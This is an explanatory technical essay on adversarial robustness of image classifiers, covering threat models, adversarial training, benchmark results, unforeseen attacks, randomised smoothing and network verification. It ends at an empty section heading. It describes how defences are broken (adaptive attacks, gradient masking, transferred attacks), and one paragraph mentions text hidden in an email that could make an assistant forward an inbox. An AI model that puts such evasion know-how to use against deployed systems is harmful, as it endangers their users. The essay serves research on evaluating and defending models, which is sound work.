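# Whether approximately robust machine learning systems stay reliable when their threat-model assumptions fail

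## Threat models, guarantees and what "approximately robust" means

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The subject began in computer security. By 2004 researchers had shown how to disguise spam from simple filters (NIST, 2025), and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for fooling neural networks. Many defences followed, and other researchers soon broke most of them. The remaining guarantees are conditional on the attacker staying within stated limits and on engineers having built the system as the proof or test assumed. Attackers have no reason to respect those limits in practice, and most real systems fit the assumptions only roughly.

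Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a small classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and picks one digit if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. The classifier got 1.6% of the images wrong. They then changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), in the direction that pushed the total towards the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much. Inputs built to cause errors are called adversarial examples.

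The collapse happens because small changes to many pixels add up. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, changing one pixel by 0.25 moves the total by only 0.0125, but changing all 784 so that they move the total in the same direction moves it by 9.8. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it, finding that the networks were less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The calculation is exact only for linear classifiers.

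### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences by researchers who had broken many of them, treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

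The attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The attacker's means are the things they can tamper with, and NIST's list of these includes the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs that the finished system receives. For attacks on inputs, researchers describe the means with a perturbation set S(x), which contains the altered inputs they assume the attacker can submit in place of the original input x. For images, S(x) often contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. For malware, it might contain every program that does the same damage as the original, however different the file looks.

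An attacker's budget can limit the size of the change (ε), the number of queries or the computing power used. NIST reports that recent attacks in which the attacker can only query the model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. On computing power, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, considered attackers who use only gradients, meaning the directions in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. They compared this restriction to the common assumption in cryptography that an adversary has limited computing time.

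The usual rule about the attacker's knowledge also comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it, so long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, arguing that defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets that standard, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Their guide recommends testing against a white-box attacker, who has the full model and its parameters. A defence that survives such an attacker also survives a black-box attacker, who has no inside knowledge of the model,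 but one tested only against a black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box attacker.

### Robustness as a formal property

A classifier f is robust at an input x if its output is the same for everything in the perturbation set:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

To score a whole system, researchers use the robust risk, which is an expected worst case. For each input x with true label y, they take the greatest loss that any permitted change can cause, and then average over inputs:

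$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \text{loss}\big(f(x'), y\big)\right].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of inputs for which S(x) contains at least one version that the classifier gets wrong, and 1 − R(f) is the robust accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier gets one of ten images wrong from the start, and three of the other nine have some altered version in S(x) that it gets wrong. The robust risk is 0.4 and the robust accuracy is 60%. Each of those three images counts once, however many of its altered versions the classifier gets wrong.

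For that reason, ordinary testing measures robust risk badly. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, while an attacker searches for it deliberately. Researchers can rarely compute the maximum exactly, so they attack the system and count the failures they find. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might find more failures.

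### Proof, failed attacks and design

A proof, or certificate, establishes that no input in S(x) changes the output, but not that the output was right. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably stable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that is confidently wrong at x stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that x may already be the product of an attack, in which case the proof shows only that the attacker's label is stable. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same class, so every input can be certified even though the classifier is useless. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs about a set of test images prove nothing about any other image. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the program that applies it may contain errors.

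Most defences have weaker support, which is that people tried to break them and failed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, so the evidence is only as good as the attempts. Their guidance centres on adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of a defence to try to defeat it. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is of little use, since their makers tuned them against earlier defences. A common problem is gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the gradients that many attacks follow without removing any bad inputs from S(x). The defence looks strong because those attacks fail, but an attacker can still succeed by estimating the gradients from queries, or by building bad inputs on a similar model and transferring them.

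The guide lists checks that expose a faulty test. Attacks should succeed more often as the permitted change grows, and should eventually succeed every time. Attacks with access to gradients should beat attacks without it, and both should beat random noise. If doubling the number of steps makes a difference, the attack had not run long enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could still pass every check. They also say that an attack outside the stated threat model may show that a defence has little practical use, but does not refute the defenders' claim.

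Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found no outcome far worse than the rest, but they acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist.

A guarantee by design comes from the software around the model. Suppose that an email assistant can read messages but has no means of sending anything. No text hidden in a message can make it forward the inbox, however badly the model behaves, and nobody has to prove anything about the model. Harm within the permitted actions remains possible, such as a false summary. So do flaws in the surrounding software, which NIST leaves to ordinary cybersecurity and which a test of the model alone will not reveal. (Brau and colleagues use "by design" for networks whose layers make a proof possible. Those guarantees rest on proof.)

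### Two meanings of "approximately robust"

A system can be approximately robust in the sense that it resists all but a few attacks within the threat model, as when an image classifier keeps a robust accuracy of 90% under the strongest known attack. It can also be approximately robust if its guarantee is proven but the assumptions behind it only nearly hold. For example, the attacker might change pixels by 0.11 when the proof covers changes of up to 0.10, or control slightly more of the training data than the defenders assumed.

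How much a leftover failure rate matters depends on who chooses the input. A classifier that withstands attack on 90% of images keeps that rate if the attacker has to work with whatever image comes along, but an attacker who can choose the image can pick from the other 10%. Retries have a similar effect on systems whose answers vary. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When the assumptions are only nearly true, reliability depends on how quickly protection declines beyond the assumed limit.

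### The continuity argument

There is a good argument that robustness declines gradually. Suppose a classifier scores each class and picks the highest. Its margin m at an input is the gap between the top two scores. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the most that the gap between the top score and any other can change per unit of distance the input moves. At distance r the margin is then at least m − Lr, so the label cannot change while r is below m/L. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal bounds of this kind for individual inputs, and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses the argument in this form.

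Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 2, so m = 3, and L = 2. The label is then safe for changes of up to 1.5. If the designers planned for changes of up to 1.0, the margin is at least 1.0 within that limit. An attacker who exceeds the limit with a change of 1.1 still leaves a margin of at least 0.8, so the label stays the same. At 1.6, the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.2, and the label may change.

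Guaranteeing a label out to a distance of 1.0 requires a margin above 2.0, and guaranteeing it out to 1.1 requires a margin above 2.2. An attacker who goes to 1.1 therefore removes the guarantee only from inputs with margins between 2.0 and 2.2. If 30 of 1,000 test images have margins in that range, the guaranteed share drops by three percentage points.

The safe distance depends on what L measures. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses L to bound how much the whole list of scores can change. One score can fall while another rises, so the safe distance becomes m/(√2·L), or about 1.06 with the numbers above.

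A large margin guarantees little if L is also large. Brau and colleagues report that ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, has a margin of 10.2 on one photograph but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to keep L at 1 is certain to keep its label on the same photograph out to about 0.24, although its margin works out to only about 0.34. L is also hard to estimate accurately for ordinary networks. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a safe overestimate, but for a normally trained network Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their estimate was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, which shortens the guaranteed distance accordingly. The standard attention layers of language models have no finite L over all inputs, because the weights they apply depend on the input, so the argument cannot be used for these layers unless engineers change the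 architecture.

Training can also make accuracy fall more sharply once attacks exceed the target strength. Some of the methods that Brau and colleagues describe reduce or remove the reward for a larger margin once an image reaches the target, so that the network uses its capacity on harder images. Margins may then cluster just above the target, and a slightly stronger attack would succeed on many images.

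### Where the continuity argument stops

Even a small and known L covers only one way of measuring distance. The worked example can use straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. In the attack on the 3s and 7s, no pixel moved by more than 0.25, but 784 changes of that size give a straight-line distance of 7, far outside a safe distance of 1.5. Moving a vertical pen stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide one column to the right switches 40 pixels between ink and no ink. The distance is about 6.3, though a reader hardly notices the change. Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Text has no pixels, so researchers who certify text classifiers count edits instead, but adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

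Carlini and colleagues, citing a critique by Justin Gilmer and others, concede that pixel distances match real threats poorly, but defend using them as an exercise because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes a stronger case, arguing that robustness under such distances is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses and that proofs end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. These are good reasons to use pixel distance as an entry test, but they don't extend the guarantee to a shifted pen stroke, which a person would see as a small breach of the threat model even though it is very large by the distance used in the proof.

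The argument also concerns scores, which change gradually, while labels flip all at once. Someone who searches will find where they flip. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated that when the boundary between classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful change to flip the label, where d is the number of values in the input. Their experiments on deep networks agreed closely. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Noise has to be larger because random pushes mostly cancel. In the digit classifier, 784 pushes with random signs typically move the total by about 0.35, whereas the attacker's pushes moved it by 9.8. Even an attacker limited to a random 1% of the available dimensions can find a harmful change only ten times larger than the smallest one.

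A system's long record of surviving noise and accidents is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave just past the limit of a guarantee. The three-point loss in the example above is also an average, and an attacker who can choose among the 1,000 images will start with the 30 that lost their protection.

Finding out how gently a real system fails means asking three questions about each case. The first is what its builders assumed about the attacker and their own system. The second is whether the assumption failed because someone went slightly past a limit, made a change the limit didn't measure, or found an attack within the limit that the testers had missed. The third is how much protection remained, measured by the inputs still classified correctly, the attempts that failed, or the time and money the attacker had to spend.

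## Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes

Much of the research on adversarial robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten things, such as a frog or a truck. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the classifier as it learns and train it on the attacked images. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and can change every pixel, but only slightly.

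### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ until its average loss on the training images is small. Adversarial training minimises the robust risk instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\right].$$

The attacker's problem is the maximum inside the brackets, and the defender's problem is the minimum outside them.

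A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. The usual perturbation set allows each value to rise or fall by up to 8 (written as 8/255), or about 3% of the full range. People still recognise the altered picture easily.

Engineers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard method in 2017. A round of training has these steps:

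1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction, for example by 2.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the limit back to the limit. If a value started at 100 and has now reached 109, it returns to 108. This is the projection.
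5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often about ten times.
6. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images, then take the next batch.

With ten attack steps, each round of training takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary round. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that there is no formal guarantee of how well a network trained this way will perform on new images, even against PGD itself.

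### How researchers test the result

The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that moves the image across a class boundary. The fourth alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

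RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models on this test. It focuses on classifiers that use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences with either feature often do little more than mask gradients. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

A normally trained network on the list correctly classifies 94.78% of untouched images and 0.0% of attacked ones. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14% on untouched images and 44.04% on attacked ones.

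### The level reached and the accuracy lost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, classifies 93.6% of unmodified images correctly. It is an existing robust network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals.

That figure has since fallen to 73.10% under an adaptive attack, in which evaluators adjusted PGD to estimate gradients through the added operation. The network without the addition, which Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, keeps 73.71%, so RobustBench ranks it first. The addition had appeared to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 0.6. Other entries fell further under extra attacks. One dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks transferred from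 the network it was based on. Another dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran standard attacks again, including 30 restarts of the one that alters square patches. In all these cases the attacker stayed within 8/255, and the standard test had missed some inputs that the network misclassified.

Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Bartoldson's team used 300 million synthetic training images, and their study suggests that more data and larger networks will not bring robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes robust accuracy as leveling off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

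Robustness also lowers accuracy on untouched images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% right, 5.9 points more than the MeanSparse model, which makes about 13 times as many errors (6.4% against 0.5%). Bunzel found an average gap of 12.0 points across all 98 robust models for this threat model.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of network. Robust models often use older designs, and the average gap shrinks to 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The leaderboard includes ordinary and robust versions of one design, WideResNet-28-10. The ordinary version gets 94.78% of untouched images right, and a robust version trained with 20 million synthetic images gets 92.44%, with a robust accuracy of 67.31%. The gap there is only 2.3 points, although the extra images probably helped. The gap is larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which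 has 1,000 classes, the most robust model gets 78.8% of untouched images right, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model, and its robust accuracy is 62.12% at a limit of only 4/255. Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur, as discussed in "How much robustness is enough".

### A larger budget

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained networks against pixel changes of up to 8/255, then tested them against changes up to 50% larger and against slight warping of the image. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three networks classified correctly. In the last column, an image counts only if the network classified it correctly under both the warping and the original attack.

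| Network | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 8/255 and warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 2.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.7 | 44.4 | 26.1 | 7.3 |

In all three networks, accuracy falls only slightly faster beyond the limit than before it. ResNet-18 loses 35.4 points as the budget grows from 0 to 8, or 4.4 points per unit, and another 19.4 points from 8 to 12, or 4.8 per unit. This is roughly what we would expect from the continuity argument, but the decline is steep. An attacker who exceeds the limit by 50% causes errors on about 40% of the images that were still classified correctly at the limit.

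A longer curve comes from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained networks at several budgets and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each test budget:

| Test budget (out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 91.0 | 87.8 | 81.6 | 71.3 | 46.5 | 23.1 |

These figures are higher than Dai's partly because the attacker had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. Each point on the curve can come from a different network, so no single network in the experiment does better than the curve. Even defenders who correctly guess the larger budget and train for it lose about a third of their accuracy when the budget doubles from 8 to 16, and half of what remains when it doubles again to 32.

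### A different kind of change

Warping did far more damage than the larger budget. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 4.4%, leaving little of what training had gained. Like the shifted pen stroke, a warp that a person barely notices may lie far outside the perturbation set. An attack that shifted the image's colours did not reduce the accuracy of any of the three networks further, so an attack's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

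Kang and colleagues measured this more widely by training 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against eight attacks at various strengths. Three of the attacks limit the size of the pixel changes. L∞ limits the largest change to any colour value, as in the 8/255 rule, L2 limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L1 limits the sum of all the changes. Elastic warps the image, and JPEG alters its compressed form. Fog, Snow and Gabor add fog, snowflakes and striped noise. An optimiser chooses the details, such as the brightness of the snowflakes, to cause an error. Each attack ran for 200 optimisation steps in testing, compared with 10 or 30 in training.

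Raw accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare, because one attack may simply be stronger than another. The researchers therefore compared each network with specialists. For an attack A they picked six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆. At each strength they recorded the best accuracy that any network trained against A itself could reach, which they called the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). A network's score against A is

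$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

For Elastic, the specialists' accuracies at the six strengths were 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. A network whose own six accuracies add up to 201 scores 50. This means it reached half the total accuracy that specialised training would have given, not that it classified half of the images correctly. Testing at six strengths matters because one network looked safe against weak warping but failed against strong warping.

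The overall score averages the results for L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, which are unforeseen attacks for a network trained only against L∞ or L2.

| L∞ training radius (out of 255) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score against L∞ | Score against L2 | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
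| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Training against small pixel changes also helps against attacks not used in training. At radius 4, it triples the unforeseen score and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than three points. As the radius increases from 4 to 32, the score against the trained attack rises from 72.1 to 88.1, but the unforeseen score falls from 42.3 to 31.8. An engineer who tested only with L∞ would pick one of the two networks at the bottom of the table, although both do worse against unforeseen attacks than the network trained at radius 4.

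Kang and colleagues attribute the fall to over-fitting, which is plausible because the training objective rewards stability only inside S(x). At radius 32 the attacker can shift every colour value by an eighth of the full range, enough to hide faint textures and soft edges. The network then has to rely on the remaining cues, probably large shapes with strong contrast. Warping or snow can damage those cues, and training didn't penalize the network for depending on them.

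The network trained at radius 32 is a worse classifier overall, but that probably explains only part of the fall. Its accuracy on untouched images is 16% lower than at radius 4, while its unforeseen score is 25% lower. Its score against L2, which is also a limit on pixel changes, is 43% lower. A loss of general accuracy alone would not be expected to reduce the score so much against an attack so similar to the one used in training.

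### Training against several attacks

L2 training did better, with a best unforeseen score of 50.7 and an accuracy of 76.8% on untouched images. This may be because an L2 budget lets the attacker change many values slightly or a few values drastically, so the network is trained on more varied attacks. L2 training improved the scores against warping, snow and striped noise, but not against fog.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks against two attacks at once, attacking each image both ways and training on whichever version gave the greater loss. Combining L∞ with L2 took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best unforeseen score from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L∞ with Elastic was worse. A network trained only against strong warping scored 91 against Elastic, while one trained against both attacks, with the same warping strength, scored 43. Networks trained specifically against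 the attack they faced generally scored above 80, and often above 90, so knowing the attack in advance helps far more than training on a substitute.

The study later grew into a larger paper with the same title, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, expanded in 2023). The larger paper has 19 attacks and uses a simpler score, the average accuracy under eight of them at medium strength. The researchers checked with human volunteers that the attacked images were still recognisable. On the full ImageNet collection, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 6.4% at radius 2, 7.9% at radius 4 and 10.0% at radius 8. The best L2 training reached 13.9%, a large relative improvement that still leaves the network failing on about six out of seven attacked images.

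The unforeseen accuracy rises throughout that range. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier reversal, because the expanded study stopped at radius 8, and in the first version the score had barely changed between 4 and 8. The evidence for a decline at 16 and 32 still comes from the 2019 experiment.

### When robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues worked out a condition under which protection should extend to a stronger attacker. Suppose that the defender trains against S(x), and that the attacker uses a larger set T(x) containing everything in S(x) and more. Split the network into a part h, which turns an image into a list of features, and a part g, which turns the features into class scores. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

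$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert\right].$$

For any image, compare the worst input in S(x) with the worst input in T(x). Both lie in T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in this definition. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most σ, and the loss function by at most ρ, the two losses differ by at most ρσ times that distance. Averaging over images gives

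$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where L_S and L_T are the expected worst-case losses over the two sets.

The defender cannot compute V(h,T) without knowing T. The bound becomes usable if the variation over T is limited by a function of the variation over S, which Dai and colleagues call an expansion function. The features of a linear h move in proportion to the input, so raising the budget from 8 to 12 multiplies the variation by exactly 1.5. If the variation was 0.2 at a budget of 8, it becomes 0.3, and with ρσ equal to 1 the expected worst-case loss rises by at most 0.3. If S(x) contains only the original image, as in ordinary training, the variation over S is zero whatever the network does on other inputs, so it cannot be used to bound the variation over T.

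For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists between different limits on pixel distance, provided the extractor does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. For deep networks, they have only measurements. In 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks, the variation over a larger or mixed L∞ and L2 perturbation set always stayed below a fixed multiple of the variation over the perturbation set used in training. They concede that the bound can be loose and that nobody knows whether the linear result extends to neural networks. The bound also applies only to the average loss, so an attacker who can choose the image may cause a higher loss.

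The theory suggests adding the variation over S to the training objective as a penalty. For the ResNet-18 in the earlier table, this raised accuracy at 12/255 from 28.1% to 33.7%, and accuracy under warping from 4.4% to 18.6%. Smoother features seem to give some protection against a different kind of change, but in this case accuracy on untouched images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

Montasser and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the learner knows nothing about the perturbation set but can consult a perfect attacker. For any given example, this attacker either finds a successful attack or confirms that none exists. They proved that this is enough for exactly those families of classifiers that can be learned from one example at a time with a limited number of mistakes. Real attack programs are imperfect, and for these the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same unchanging program.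 If the attacker adapts, the number of successful attacks is limited only if the learner can see each one, find out the true label and update the classifier. A defender can therefore use this result only where someone notices the attacks and can replace the model.

### More data and larger networks

Networks without adversarial training have also become harder to fool with unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network with ordinary training on a large image collection. Its accuracy was 0.0% under L∞ attacks at 4/255, the standard threat model, but 19.2% under the unforeseen attacks. A smaller network of the same family with adversarial training scored much higher under the L∞ attacks (58.0%) but only slightly higher under the unforeseen ones (22.3%). The best network in the study, DINOv2, learned from a large curated collection without labels and averaged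 about 27% on the unforeseen attacks.

Adding or augmenting training data also helps adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues reported an unforeseen accuracy of 41.5% for L∞ training on the original images and 51.5% with 50 million generated ones. The comparison is imperfect because the training radius also changed, from 8/255 to 4/255. A cleaner test kept the radius at 8/255 and added PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. Unforeseen accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and accuracy on untouched images rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix without adversarial training reached an unforeseen accuracy of only 15.0%.

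Zimmerli and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on scale. They tested 36 networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with attacks that included colour shifts, geometric masks laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the attack. This rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters.

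Large networks usually get more data, so the researchers also fitted both factors together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

For a network of fixed size, training on ten times as much data lowers the success rate by less than half a percentage point. Data quality may matter more than quantity. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%. Networks trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

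These attacks did not use gradients to search for each network's weaknesses, so the results measure resistance to unusual images better than resistance to a determined attacker. Similarly, when Kaufmann and colleagues ran their own attacks without optimisation, the results tracked those of a standard test of blur and bad weather. When they added optimisation, the results were more like those of L∞ and L2 attacks.

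Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 networks on images partly covered by coloured geometric masks. This protected the networks against masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not against masks in new colours.

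## Image classifiers with a mathematical certificate

Better attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of several models on RobustBench, but no attack within the stated limit can overturn a correct certificate. Researchers certify image classifiers in two main ways. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, while neural network verification analyses the network's arithmetic directly. Both kinds of proof apply to a mathematical model of the classifier and one way of measuring changes, but an attacker targets a program running on a real machine and can alter the image in any way.

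### Randomised smoothing

Engineers can apply smoothing to any classifier f. They add Gaussian noise to the image, which shifts each colour value by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and record the class that f returns. The smoothed classifier g is defined as the class that f would return most often over all possible noise. Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimated it with the following procedure:

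1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each and note the most common class, A.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many of them f assigns to A. The copies must be fresh because A may have won the first vote by luck.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on the true probability of A, low enough that the chance of overestimating it is at most 0.1%.
4. If p_A is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, no other class can have a probability above p_B = 1 − p_A.
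5. Return A together with the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier returns A for every image within a straight-line distance of 0.64 of the original, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

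The formula holds because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would suffer most from such a move, given only that it assigns A to a share p_A of the original cloud. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, a move of length r lowers the probability of A to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

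and no other classifier does worse. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for r gives R. In the example, A keeps at least 75% of the vote after a move of 0.3 and at least half after a move of 0.64.

This is the continuity argument with a known slope. The margin is the gap between the two Φ⁻¹ values, 2.56, and it can shrink by at most 2/σ = 4 per unit of distance. The safe distance R is therefore 2.56/4 = 0.64. The slope depends on the noise, not the network, so smoothing works even for large networks whose own Lipschitz constants give no useful bound. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would cause the smoothed classifier's label to change.

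"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports ImageNet classifiers with a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose label is both correct and certified at that radius. Adding more noise to the images allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The classifier with the highest certified accuracy at 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for the classifier with the highest certified accuracy at 3.0.

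Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, whereas an uncertified prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies A, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would require about 24 million copies.

### Verifying the network itself

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a perturbation set and tries to prove that no perturbation in the set changes the label. A simple method tracks ranges of values through the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its result lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which replace negative results with zero, so the range passed to the next layer is 0 to 0.9. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class at the network's output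 is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation in the set can change the label.

The ranges are usually too wide, because the method combines worst cases that may never occur together. It can therefore fail to certify an image that is robust, which makes it an incomplete verifier. A complete verifier settles every case, given enough time. Some treat a ReLU network as many linear pieces and check every piece that the altered image could reach. The number of combinations doubles with each unit that might be on or off. As of 2019, no complete verifier had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

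Unlike smoothing, this kind of proof has no sampling error, but using it has greatly reduced accuracy. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) examined 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained to keep these ranges narrow for changes of up to 8/255. The best had a certified accuracy of 29.2%. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues is 44% accurate under AutoAttack at the same limit, but without a proof.

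### Changes outside the certified distance

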